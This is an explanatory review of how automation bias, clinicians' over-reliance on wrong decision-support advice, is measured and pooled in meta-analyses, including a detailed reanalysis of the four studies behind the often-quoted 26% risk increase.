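# Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Automation Bias: How Large and How Consistent Is the Effect?

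## Automation bias and how its size is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching and checking for oneself, so that the aid's errors become the user's errors. Most of the early research came from aviation and process control, where pilots and operators use systems that monitor, warn and recommend. In medicine the aid is usually a clinical decision support system (CDSS), software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or interpretations about a patient. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) repeats a definition from the aviation work, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

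These aids mostly help. In her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) did a systematic review (a search by fixed rules for all the studies on a question) and found that users performed better overall with an aid in most of the studies. But when an aid is wrong, which happens less often, someone may get a case wrong that they would have got right alone. Estimates of how often this happens differ because researchers count different things and compare them with different baselines.

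### Commission and omission errors

A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an aid. For example, a doctor enters a newly admitted patient's usual medicines into an electronic prescribing system, which mistakenly warns that one of them is dangerous. The doctor leaves it out, although the patient needs it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a doctor enters two medicines that interact badly, sees no alert, assumes the combination is safe, and prescribes both.

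Lyell and colleagues tested both correct and incorrect software alerts in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. In some scenarios the software flagged it. In others the software missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, and in the rest there was no checking software. The students had a standard drug reference on screen throughout, and the researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

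Complacency is a related concept. It means monitoring an automated system too little, typically when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, whereas automation bias concerns how people use an aid's output when they make decisions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

Someone who makes an error while using an aid may have made the same error without it. In the prescribing experiment, students with no software missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. Any estimate of automation bias therefore needs a comparison condition for performance under wrong advice.

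### The choice of comparison

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose doctors decide whether X-rays show a fracture. They are right in 60% of cases when working alone, 80% when a software aid gives correct advice, and 45% when it gives wrong advice. Suppose also that the X-rays are equally hard in all three conditions, which an experimenter can arrange through random assignment.

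These doctors' accuracy with wrong advice is 15 percentage points lower than with no advice and 35 points lower than with correct advice. The larger figure combines the 15 points of harm from wrong advice with the 20 points of benefit from correct advice, and a study with no unaided condition cannot separate the two. If the doctors ignored all wrong advice and relied on their own judgment, they would be right in 60% of the wrong-advice cases. A comparison with correct advice would still show a loss of 20 points, even though there was no automation bias.

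Automation bias is also harder to measure when the aid makes its own mistakes than when an experimenter plants them. Software may well fail on the cases that people also find hard, so people's lower accuracy on those cases may partly reflect how hard they are.

The prescribing experiment is useful because it randomly assigned scenarios to all three conditions. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts, 49.1% with no software and 77.8% when the software failed to warn them. The miss rate when the software failed was therefore 28.7 percentage points higher than with no software and 69.5 points higher than with correct alerts. Both comparisons are valid, but only the first isolates the harm of having a faulty aid.

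Other studies have no separate unaided group. Each participant gives an answer, sees the advice, and can then revise the answer. These studies measure negative switches, which are changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing advice. Older clinical papers call them negative consultations. In the X-ray example, suppose the doctors are initially right in 60 of 100 cases where the advice is wrong. After seeing the advice, they abandon the right answer in 18 of those 60 cases. In 3 other cases, they correct a mistake of their own even though the aid agreed with it. They finish with 45 right answers. The net loss is the same 15 points as before, but there were 18 negative switches.

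The reported rate still depends on the denominator. Eighteen switches from a right answer to a wrong one are 18% of the wrong-advice cases, but 30% of the wrong-advice cases in which the doctor was right at first. If the aid is wrong in 30% of cases, and no doctor abandons a right answer when the advice is correct, the same 18 switches are 5.4% of all cases in the study. This last percentage falls when the experimenter makes the aid more accurate, even if doctors follow wrong advice just as readily.

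Goddard regards negative switches as the clearest measure of automation bias because they record an actual change of mind. However, people sometimes change an answer simply because they have had a second look, and without a control group no one can tell how often this happens. Also, if automation bias means letting the aid replace one's own search, a design that makes people search before they consult the aid removes some of the opportunity for it. The negative switch rate may therefore understate the bias that occurs when the advice is on the screen from the start.

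A fourth quantity is the share of wrong advice that people follow. In the X-ray example it is 55%, because with a yes-or-no question every wrong final answer agrees with the wrong advice. But in 37 of those 55 cases the doctor had the wrong answer before seeing the advice. Goddard objects that the measure mixes people whom the aid misled with people who were already mistaken. Doctors who never saw the advice would still give the same wrong answer 40% of the time. This overlap matters less when many different wrong answers are possible, since a person's own mistake will then seldom match the aid's.

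The same behaviour from the same doctors therefore gives all of these results:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against no advice | 60% − 45% | 15 points |
| Loss against correct advice | 80% − 45% | 35 points |
| Negative switches, of all wrong-advice cases | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Negative switches, of answers that began right | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| Negative switches, of all cases (aid wrong in 30%) | 18% × 0.3 | 5.4% |
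| Wrong advice followed | 55 of 100 | 55% |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people working with AI and found that they used inconsistent measures. Thirteen reported "over-reliance", which is how often people agreed with incorrect advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Nine reported "relative self-reliance", which is how often people who began with the right answer kept it after receiving wrong advice. The X-ray doctors would score 55% on the first measure and 70% (42 of 60) on the second. Some of the experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answers, whether or not the AI was right. Those figures mix automation bias with sensible use of a good tool. Twenty of the 22 experiments used the two-step design at least in part, so the reservation about making people answer first applies to most of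 them too.

An aid can cause a large automation bias and still be useful, so none of these quantities shows whether the aid helps overall. If the software in the example is right in 70% of cases, the doctors' overall accuracy with it is 69.5%, compared with 60% alone. It improves their accuracy as long as it is right in more than about 43% of cases. Averaging over all cases therefore tends to hide the bias.

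### Ratios and the starting error rate

Two studies with the same comparison condition can still look very different if one reports a difference and the other a ratio. The usual ratio in clinical work is the risk ratio (RR), the proportion of errors in one group divided by the proportion in another:

RR = (errors with wrong advice ÷ cases with wrong advice) ÷ (errors without advice ÷ cases without advice)

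An RR of 1 means no difference. The X-ray doctors make errors in 55% of cases with wrong advice and 40% without advice, so the RR is 55/40, or about 1.38. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points, which is easy to confuse with the relative increase in errors of about 38%.

A second, more experienced group of doctors might err in only 10% of cases when working alone. If wrong advice raises their error rate by the same 15 percentage points, to 25%, their RR is 25/10, or 2.5. The two groups are equally susceptible in percentage points, but the risk ratio makes the experienced doctors seem far worse affected, only because they made fewer errors to begin with.

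The risk ratio (RR) also cannot exceed 1 divided by the risk in the comparison group, according to the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. For doctors who already err in 40% of cases, the highest possible RR is 2.5, which they would reach only by getting every case wrong. The experienced doctors reach 2.5 while erring in only 25% of cases. Hard tasks, on which unaided people do badly, therefore cannot produce ratios as large as easy tasks can.

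Counting correct answers instead of errors reverses the ranking. The first group's accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, a ratio of 0.75, and the experienced group's falls from 90% to 75%, a ratio of 0.83, so the relative drop is larger in the first group.

In the prescribing experiment, students wrongly left out the safe comparison medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without software and 64.3% when the software gave a false alarm against it, a rise of 56.9 points and a risk ratio of about 8.7. Omission errors rose from 49.1% without software to 77.8% when it failed to give an alert, a rise of 28.7 points and a ratio of about 1.6. False alarms raised errors by roughly twice as many points as missing alerts did. The gap looks much wider in ratios, mostly because students seldom left out a safe medicine without software.

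*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), the statistics chapter in Cochrane's handbook, reports that relative measures tend to be more consistent across studies than absolute ones, so there is still good reason to pool ratios. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues suggest converting the pooled ratio back into absolute terms for a stated starting risk. Without that step, a relative increase, including the often-quoted 26% for wrong clinical advice, does not show how many extra errors to expect.

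Studies in this literature also use the odds ratio and Hedges' g. The odds ratio divides the odds of an error in one group by the odds in another. For the first group of X-ray doctors it is (55/45) ÷ (40/60), or 1.83, compared with a risk ratio of 1.38 from the same data. Cochrane warns that authors often read odds ratios as if they were risk ratios, which exaggerates the effect when errors are common, as they are in most experiments on wrong advice. Hedges' g is used for scores and averages. It is the difference between group means in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. A loss of 15 points gives a g of about 1 if participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 30, so g depends on how much participants' scores vary as well as on how much the advice harmed their performance.

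### How a meta-analysis combines studies

A meta-analysis statistically combines results from two or more studies. The analyst first extracts the same kind of effect from each study, such as a risk ratio comparing advice with no advice, along with its standard error, which indicates how far chance could have moved the result. The effects must be of the same kind for their average to be meaningful. The 15-point and 35-point losses in the X-ray example measure different effects, so their average of 25 points would measure neither.

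Suppose the X-ray study had 200 cases with wrong advice and 200 without, with 110 and 80 errors. Analysts work with the natural logarithm of a ratio, because on that scale a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect. Here the logarithm of the RR is 0.32 and its standard error is 0.11. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.11 to 1.70. (This treats the cases as independent. If each doctor reads many X-rays they are not quite that, and the proper interval will usually be wider.)

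The second stage is a weighted average of the effects. In the common inverse-variance method, the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, so that precise studies count for more:

M = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ SEᵢ²

M is the pooled effect, yᵢ is the effect in study i (the logarithm, for a ratio), and Σ means the sum over all studies. A small second study with 50 cases and 20 errors in each condition would have an RR of 1. When the two are pooled, the first study gets 84% of the weight and the second 16%. The pooled RR is 1.31, much closer to the larger study's RR than a simple average would be.

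This calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, which usually rests on the assumption that every study estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. In a random-effects analysis, the analyst assumes that the true effects vary around a mean, usually in a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates the standard deviation of that distribution, called tau (τ). Each study's weight becomes 1 ÷ (SEᵢ² + τ²). With a tau of 0.2 in the two-study example, the large study's share of the weight drops to 66% and the pooled RR to 1.23. Small studies gain influence because each one is a separate observation of how effects vary, which is a drawback if they are also the biased ones.

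*Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (Brini and Leung, 2026), a tutorial for people who write medical reviews, recommends random effects in nearly every case. Deeks and colleagues decline to give a universal rule. The random-effects assumption seems more natural for automation bias, because there is little reason to expect a misread heart tracing and a false drug alert to mislead people to exactly the same degree. Under this assumption, the pooled figure is the mean of a range of true effects, and it may not match the effect for any particular aid or group of users.

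Two statistics describe the variation around the mean, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. The first, I², estimates the share of the observed variation between results that reflects heterogeneity rather than chance. If four studies each had 200 cases per condition and about the same precision as the X-ray study, with a pooled RR of 1.38 and a tau of 0.2, I² would be about 78%. With a quarter as many cases in each study, it would fall to about 46% because chance would account for more of the scatter, even though the true effects would be just as spread out. For this reason, Brini and Leung advise against labelling I² values low or high. Deeks and colleagues offer rough bands, classing 75% and above as considerable, but caution that the estimate is very uncertain when there are few studies.

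The prediction interval is more informative. It is the range in which one would expect the true effect of a new, similar study to fall, and Deeks and colleagues give a simple formula for it:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

SE(M) is the standard error of the pooled mean, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. For the four invented studies, the prediction interval runs from an RR of 0.66 to 2.86, while a conventional confidence interval runs only from 1.10 to 1.72. The confidence interval estimates where the mean lies, whereas the prediction interval estimates how widely effects spread around it. A reader who saw only the confidence interval would conclude that wrong advice reliably increases errors, but the prediction interval is also compatible with wrong advice doing no harm in some settings and nearly tripling errors in others.

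That conventional confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the estimate of tau as exact, and four studies are too few to estimate reliably how much effects vary. The Hartung-Knapp method (also called Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman) allows for this uncertainty. It recalculates the standard error from the scatter of the results and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution. The multiplier increases as the number of studies falls. With four studies it is 3.18, and the confidence interval in the example widens to between 0.96 and 1.97. The interval now includes 1, so the result no longer excludes the possibility of no average effect.

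Brini and Leung recommend Hartung-Knapp as the primary method. Deeks and colleagues agree that it performs better in most situations but are more cautious about using it with very few studies. With two studies, the multiplier is 12.71, which can make the interval too wide to be useful. Deeks and colleagues advise running both methods and comparing the results when there are only two or three studies. They also warn that prediction intervals from a handful of studies can be misleadingly wide or narrow, and they suggest a minimum of about five studies, while Brini and Leung would normally want ten.

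The Hartung-Knapp correction can also produce an interval that is too narrow when a few small studies happen to agree so closely that the estimate of tau is zero and I² is 0%. An I² of 0% from four studies is weak evidence that the true effects are the same, because a meta-analysis of four studies has little power to detect differences between them.

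## Wrong clinical advice compared with no advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the best-known meta-analysis of automation bias in 2012 as part of a systematic review. The meta-analysis combines four clinical experiments, with an I² of 0%, and is the source of the often-quoted finding that wrong advice from a clinical decision support system raises the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. Goddard's thesis gives a fuller account of the search, the counts for each study and the forest plot, which shows each study's result and the pooled result on one scale.

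### From 13,821 records to four studies

Between September 2009 and January 2010, Goddard searched PubMed/MEDLINE and CINAHL (medicine and nursing), PsycInfo (psychology), IEEE Xplore (engineering) and Web of Science (multidisciplinary). She accepted papers from any year, but only in English, and in PubMed she looked only for randomised trials and comparative studies. After removing duplicates, she had 13,821 records. She screened titles and abstracts to cut these to 467, then picked 119 to read in full, of which 64 were useful. Nine more papers from reference lists and one from personal correspondence brought the total to 74. As a check, a second person screened a sample of 100 abstracts and chose all 13 that Goddard had chosen, plus four others.

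About two in five of the 74 studies dealt with health care and more than a third with aviation. Most of the researchers were testing whether an aid helped, and few had set out to measure automation bias, so Goddard had to extract the effects of wrong advice from their results. She also collected findings on what makes the bias stronger or weaker, which she summarised in words rather than pooling. For example, inexperienced users seemed more prone to it in several studies, and in one trial of diagnostic software, doctors were more likely to follow wrong suggestions that appeared prominently on the screen.

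Only four studies were similar enough to combine. All four were in health care and had a comparison group without decision support, at least by Goddard's classification. The aids gave advice as text without interrupting the user, and the errors were errors of commission. These conditions ruled out the aviation studies, which mostly used alarms, and the studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, which had mixed results. They also ruled out four before-and-after studies because these had no control group. In those four studies, negative switches occurred in 6% to 11% of cases.

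Goddard also required high quality scores, and her scoring may have favoured studies that found an effect. One checklist covered conduct and reporting, such as randomisation and blinding. The other covered relevance to the review, and it gave more points to papers that reported an automation bias effect than to those that did not mention one. A trial that found no harm from wrong advice, and therefore said little about automation bias, would have scored lower. Goddard introduces the pooled studies as four papers that "found that participant accuracy decreased" with wrong advice, so the direction of the results may have influenced which studies were included.

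At least one trial in Goddard's appendix seems eligible for her pooled analysis but had the opposite result. In 1995 Guerlain and colleagues asked 32 medical technologists to identify antibodies in blood samples, with or without a program that criticised their reasoning as they worked. The technologists tended to do better with the program, even on a case that its knowledge base did not fully cover. Goddard may have left the trial out because the program commented on the technologists' work instead of proposing an answer.

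### What the 26% means

Three of the four studies concern electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The fourth concerns pumps that deliver drugs to children in intensive care. The table shows the counts from Goddard's forest plot and the percentages and differences calculated from them.

| Study | Errors with the aid | Errors in the comparison group | Difference (points) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
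|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues (1995) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 17.1 | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) | 43.4% |
| Tsai and colleagues (2003) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 8.3 | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 34.0% |
| Sowan (2006) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 12.5 | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) | 12.8% |
| Southern and Arnsten (2009) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 14.7 | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) | 9.8% |
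| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 11.8 | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) | 100% |

Simple addition gives an error rate of about 54% with the aid and 42% without it. That is about 12 extra errors per 100 readings with the aid, or roughly one in five of the answers that would otherwise have been right. The 26% that Goddard calculated with a random-effects model is a relative increase, not a rise of 26 percentage points. If the same ratio held for clinicians who err in only 10% of cases, their error rate would rise to 12.6%, or fewer than three extra errors per 100 cases.

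These numbers apply only to cases in which the aid is wrong. If the aid were wrong in one case in ten, the 12 extra errors per 100 cases with wrong advice would come to about 1.2 per 100 cases overall.

The weights are surprising at first. Hillson and colleagues' study supplies 14% of the readings and 43% of the weight. The reason is the formula for the standard error of the logarithm of a risk ratio:

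SE² = 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂

Here a and b are the numbers of errors with and without the aid, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readings. As the error rate in a group approaches 100%, 1/a approaches 1/n₁ and the two cancel out. The doctors in Hillson and colleagues' study erred so often that SE² is 0.0098 with only 120 readings, compared with 0.0125 with 360 readings in Tsai and colleagues' study.

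The same high error rate also limits the risk ratio in the study with the most influence on the average. With 70% errors in the comparison group, the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.43 even if every doctor with the aid had been wrong every time. Pooling the same counts as odds ratios reduces the study's weight to about 9% and gives a pooled result of 1.68.

### What the four studies counted as errors

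Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 family doctors and general internists in and around Minneapolis and St Paul ten short case histories, each with an ECG. About half the doctors, chosen at random, also received the computer's report on each ECG. They spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG than the others and agreed more often with the real patient's diagnosis.

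The report was wrong in three of the ten cases, and only these three went into the meta-analysis. In one, 16 of 21 doctors who saw the report gave its wrong answer, compared with 8 of 19 who did not see it, a gap of 34 percentage points. The gaps in the other two cases were 12 points (19 of 21 against 15 of 19) and 6 points (20 of 21 against 17 of 19). Only the largest gap was statistically significant. In the other two cases, most doctors who did not see the computer's report gave the same wrong answer anyway, so the report could mislead very few.

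In a 2003 trial, Tsai and colleagues asked 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) to interpret ECGs with or without a computer interpretation. The computer was wrong on 12 of the 54 findings. On those 12, the residents were right 56.7% of the time without the computer interpretation and 48.3% with it. The meta-analysis uses these figures, so it counts every wrong answer as an error, whereas for Hillson and colleagues' study it counts only wrong answers that matched the computer's report.

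This difference in counting has a large effect. Goddard also records that Tsai's residents agreed with the wrong interpretation 67.7% of the time when they saw it and 34.6% when they did not. These figures exactly match percentages of the errors (63 of 93 and 27 of 78). They cannot be percentages of all readings, because only 51.7% of the readings with the computer's help were wrong. If they are percentages of the errors, the computer's own mistake appeared in 35% of readings by residents who saw it and 15% of readings by residents who did not, a risk ratio of 2.3. Other errors fell from 51 without the computer's help to 30 with it. It seems that some residents would have been wrong anyway and gave the computer's wrong answer instead of their own.

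Total errors are the right measure of how much accuracy falls, and errors that match the advice are a better measure of how far it steers people, but a meta-analysis should use the same measure throughout. The four studies agree so well partly because of which errors were counted. Counting Tsai's errors the way Goddard counted Hillson's raises the pooled risk ratio from 1.26 to about 1.51 and I² from 0% to about 63%.

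In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents at teaching conferences a brief case and a single ECG, on handouts drawn from a concealed stack. On 56 handouts, the ECG included a computer interpretation warning of a heart attack, and on 49 it had no interpretation. The patient actually had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, according to *Article review* (2010), a medical blog's summary of the trial. The false warning had no significant effect on how the residents read the ECG (p = 0.62), but it did affect the treatment they chose. Of the residents who saw the warning, 30% chose urgent revascularisation, an invasive procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not.

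The meta-analysis almost certainly counts each resident in this trial twice, once for reading the ECG and once for deciding whether to recommend the procedure, so a resident who misread the ECG and then acted on the misreading counts as two errors. The forest plot lists 112 and 98 observations, exactly twice the size of the two groups. In the published results, 17 residents with the warning and 5 without it recommended the procedure. Forty-eight residents misread the tracing as diagnostic of a heart attack or of poor blood supply to the heart. Of these, 54% of those with the warning and 25% of those without it recommended the procedure. Given the totals of 17 and 5, these percentages are possible only if 28 of the 48 had the warning and 20 did not. Adding misreadings and recommendations gives 28 + 17 = 45 errors with the warning and 20 + 5 = 25 without it, which match the error counts in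 the forest plot.

Goddard's description of the trial contains other slips. She gives the group sizes, 49 and 56, as the numbers of incorrect interpretations, and her appendix lists the computer's mistake as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

Correcting the double count barely changes the pooled result, which is 1.23 with misreadings alone and 1.27 with recommendations alone. It has a larger effect on the trial's own risk ratio. The published 1.57 combines a ratio of about 1.2 for misreading the ECG with one of about 3.0 for recommending the procedure. Southern and Arnsten concluded that a study of readings alone will underestimate the effect on clinical decisions.

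The pump study is the hardest to justify including. In *The effect of a computerized physician order entry system*, Sowan (2006) had 36 nurses check infusion pump settings against doctors' orders in a simulation. Each nurse used both computerised and handwritten orders, in a random sequence. The nurses missed 38 of 72 wrongly programmed pumps with the computerised orders and 29 of 72 with the handwritten orders, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

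The nurses had an order to check against in both conditions, so this study does not compare advice with no advice. The computerised orders were also correct, and the mistakes were in the pump settings. Each computerised order included a table of dose rates, and according to Goddard's summary, nurses who used a calculator instead tended to make more errors. Some of the errors may therefore have come from relying on the computer too little. Without this study, the pooled risk ratio is still 1.26, but all the evidence for it is about reading ECGs.

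### How wide the interval should be

The published interval, from 1.11 to 1.44, treats the 834 observations as independent. They came from only 211 clinicians. Each doctor in Hillson and colleagues' study supplied three, and each resident in Tsai's about twelve. A doctor who is poor at reading ECGs will tend to get several of them wrong, so another reading from the same doctor adds less information than a reading from a new one. The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by a design effect:

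design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the number of readings per person. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's readings are, from 0 (no more alike than readings from different people) to 1 (identical). It can't be calculated from the published counts. A design effect of 1.5 is a reasonable assumption, since it corresponds to an ICC of 0.25 with three readings per person or about 0.05 with twelve. It widens the interval to 1.08–1.48. This correction may be too large for the pump study, because each nurse worked under both conditions and differences between nurses partly cancel out.

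The studies also used very few ECGs. Southern and Arnsten used one, which they list as a limitation. Hillson and colleagues used three with wrong reports, and the effect ranged from 6 to 34 points across them. Correcting for repeated readings by the same people does not account for this variation between ECGs. A different set of ECGs could have produced a noticeably larger or smaller average, however many doctors read them.

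Having only four studies adds further uncertainty. The Hartung-Knapp method accounts for this by raising the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.18. But the four results are closer together than would usually be expected from chance alone, so the method also lowers the standard error from 0.065 to 0.045. The two changes mostly offset each other, and the interval runs from 1.09 to 1.46, almost the same as the published one. A more cautious analyst would use the larger multiplier with the original standard error, so that chance agreement between studies doesn't narrow the interval, and would get 1.03 to 1.55. Also applying the design effect of 1.5 widens the interval to between 0.98 and 1.63, which no longer excludes the possibility of no effect.

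| Calculation | Pooled risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.44 |
| Design effect of 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.08 to 1.48 |
| Hartung-Knapp, standard form | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.46 |
| Multiplier of 3.18, original standard error | 1.26 | 1.03 to 1.55 |
| Multiplier of 3.18 and design effect of 1.5 | 1.26 | 0.98 to 1.63 |
| Southern and Arnsten's trial: misreadings only | 1.23 | 1.08 to 1.40 |
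| Southern and Arnsten's trial: recommendations only | 1.27 | 1.08 to 1.48 |
| Without the pump study | 1.26 | 1.10 to 1.44 |
| Tsai's trial: only errors that match the computer's | 1.51 | 1.16 to 1.98 |

Each row changes the published analysis only in the way its label describes. The design effect is assumed, and a larger one would widen the intervals further.

### Reasons to believe there is an effect

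An interval that just reaches 1 is weak evidence that wrong advice does no harm. All four results are in the same direction, as are all three of Hillson and colleagues' misleading cases. The way Goddard chose the studies makes this agreement somewhat weaker evidence, but it still counts because some individual trials found clear effects that don't depend on the pooling. In Southern and Arnsten's trial, where little but the printout differed between the groups, residents were three times as likely to recommend an invasive procedure after a false warning.

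Later experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), people interpreted ECGs with diagnoses suggested by a computer. The suggestions improved accuracy overall, but accuracy fell substantially when the computer suggested only one diagnosis and it was wrong. In Lyell and colleagues' randomised prescribing experiment, the risk of error compared with using no software was about 1.6 times as high when the software failed to give an alert and 8.7 times as high when it gave a false alarm.

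Both of those ratios are above 1.44, the top of the published interval. Because the meta-analysis estimates zero variation between studies, its model implies that the true effect in a new study of the same kind should be close to 1.26. The prescribing experiment used a different task, and its alerts interrupted the user, so it does not contradict the estimate for ECGs, but it shows that 1.26 is a poor guide to other clinical tasks.

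Goddard's review also includes some evidence from real patients, in a 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues that re-examined 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients. The computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation on 442 of the ECGs, affecting 382 patients. The doctor who ordered the test corrected the mistake for about three-quarters of these patients but not for the other 92 (24%), and 39 (10%) received inappropriate treatment, such as drugs to prevent blood clots, because of the wrong report. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these doctors would have made the same diagnosis without the computer.

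Taken with these studies, the meta-analysis is good evidence that wrong computer reports mislead some doctors who read ECGs, but much weaker evidence of how many. Goddard called the analysis "small, indicative" when she presented the result.

### How the figure is cited

In the next chapter of her thesis, Goddard omits this qualification from a sentence saying that automated advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. The preceding lines make clear that she means incorrect advice. Quoted alone, however, the sentence would suggest that decision support in general makes clinicians' decisions worse, whereas most of the studies she reviewed found that users did better with an aid. The sentence also omits the size of the analysis and the baseline error rate.

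*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a legal paper about public decision-making, takes a broader claim from the same review. It describes the review as an extensive one of 74 papers and quotes its conclusion that the bias seems "fairly robust and generic" in different areas of research. There is some basis for "generic", since the 74 studies include examples from many fields. But only four of them contributed to the pooled estimate, and the legal paper notes that until recently there was no evidence from public administration. To apply the 26% to officials who decide benefit claims, for example, one would need to know how often they make mistakes without software, and to assume that a wrong recommendation influences them about as much as a wrong ECG report influences a doctor.

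## Clinicians' answers before and after advice

The pooled risk ratio of 1.26 compares error rates with and without advice, so it cannot show whether a particular clinician abandoned a correct answer. Before-and-after studies record this by having each clinician answer the same case before and after seeing the advice. This design largely cancels out differences in clinicians' skill and case difficulty, but few of these studies have a control group to show how many answers would have changed without advice.

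Giving a first answer may also make people defend it. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a randomised trial with 297 general practitioners (GPs), offers some evidence of this. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before gathering further information about each simulated patient. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw which other diagnoses they could not yet rule out. Compared with GPs who had no support, the first group had 1.31 times the odds of a correct diagnosis (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66), and their accuracy was 6 percentage points higher. The second group's odds ratio was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), which is compatible with no benefit.

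The two intervals overlap a good deal and the lists differed in kind, so the trial does not prove that committing to a diagnosis makes people resist advice. If commitment does have this effect, people probably resist wrong advice as well as right advice, which is another reason negative switch rates may understate automation bias.

### Four studies from 1999 to 2006

The range of 6% to 11% in Goddard's review comes from four studies. Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested two programs that suggest diagnoses. In 12% of cases clinicians had the correct diagnosis after consulting the program but not before, and in 6% they had it before but not after. Berner and colleagues (2003) found that clinicians using diagnostic software switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 21 of 272 cases (8%).

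In the other two studies, clinicians searched for information. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) found that correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after clinicians used an online search system, although 7% of answers went from right to wrong. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, a paper on the same experiment, reports that 44 doctors and 31 senior nurses each had to find documents to help them answer eight questions. One question was whether the evidence supports putting ventilation tubes in the ears of a child with normal hearing (it does not). The system gave no recommendation, so the 7% could include a nurse who found a sound guideline, misread it and changed a right answer to a wrong one. Some of the 7% may therefore have little to do with automation bias.

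The highest rate, 11%, comes from McKibbon and Fridsma (2006), who let primary care doctors choose their own electronic sources. Goddard describes 26 participants answering 46 cases each, or nearly 1,200 answers. But *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, a later research protocol, gives 46 questions in total, shared among 23 clinicians, who answered 18 correctly before searching and 19 after. By those counts, 11% is five answers that went from right to wrong, and six others must have gone from wrong to right. The 95% interval for five out of 46 is about 5% to 23%, so the difference between this study and the other three could easily be chance.

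The rates are much higher as a share of the answers that were initially right. Westbrook's clinicians changed 7 of every 29 right answers to wrong ones, or 24%, and McKibbon's changed 5 of every 18, or 28%. Even these percentages include many cases in which nothing the clinicians read was wrong. A better denominator would be the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, but Goddard notes that the four papers did not state how reliable the aids were.

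### Goddard's prescribing experiment

Goddard therefore ran an experiment that controlled how often the advice was wrong. Twenty-six British GPs each read 20 case descriptions on a website. For each case they typed a prescription, rated their confidence in it, saw a suggestion from simulated software, and could then change their prescription. The suggestion was wrong in six cases, chosen at random, and right in the other 14. Goddard told the GPs beforehand that some suggestions might be wrong.

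Correct prescriptions rose from 262 of 520 (50.4%) to 303 (58.3%). The GPs corrected 68 wrong answers and abandoned 27 right ones, and 15 of the 26 GPs abandoned at least one. Those 27 negative switches give four different rates:

| Denominator | Calculation | Negative switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 27 of 520 | 5.2% |
| All answers that began right | 27 of 262 | 10.3% |
| All wrong-advice cases | 27 of 156 | 17.3% |
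| Wrong-advice cases that began right | 27 of about 79 | about 34% |

The 79 is an estimate. The simulator assigned wrong advice at random, so about 50.4% of the 156 wrong-advice cases should have begun with a right answer. The last two rows also assume that all 27 switches followed wrong advice, as Goddard does when she calculates the 17.3%. The 34% is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 45% even before allowing for each GP having answered many cases.

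The first and last rows are connected by a simple formula:

negative switches as a share of all cases = share with wrong advice × share of those that began right × share of those abandoned

In this experiment the overall rate is 30% × 50.4% × 34%, or 5.2%. Only the last factor measures how often GPs give up a right answer when the software contradicts it. If GPs behaved the same way with software that was wrong in 10% of cases instead of 30%, the overall rate would be 1.7%.

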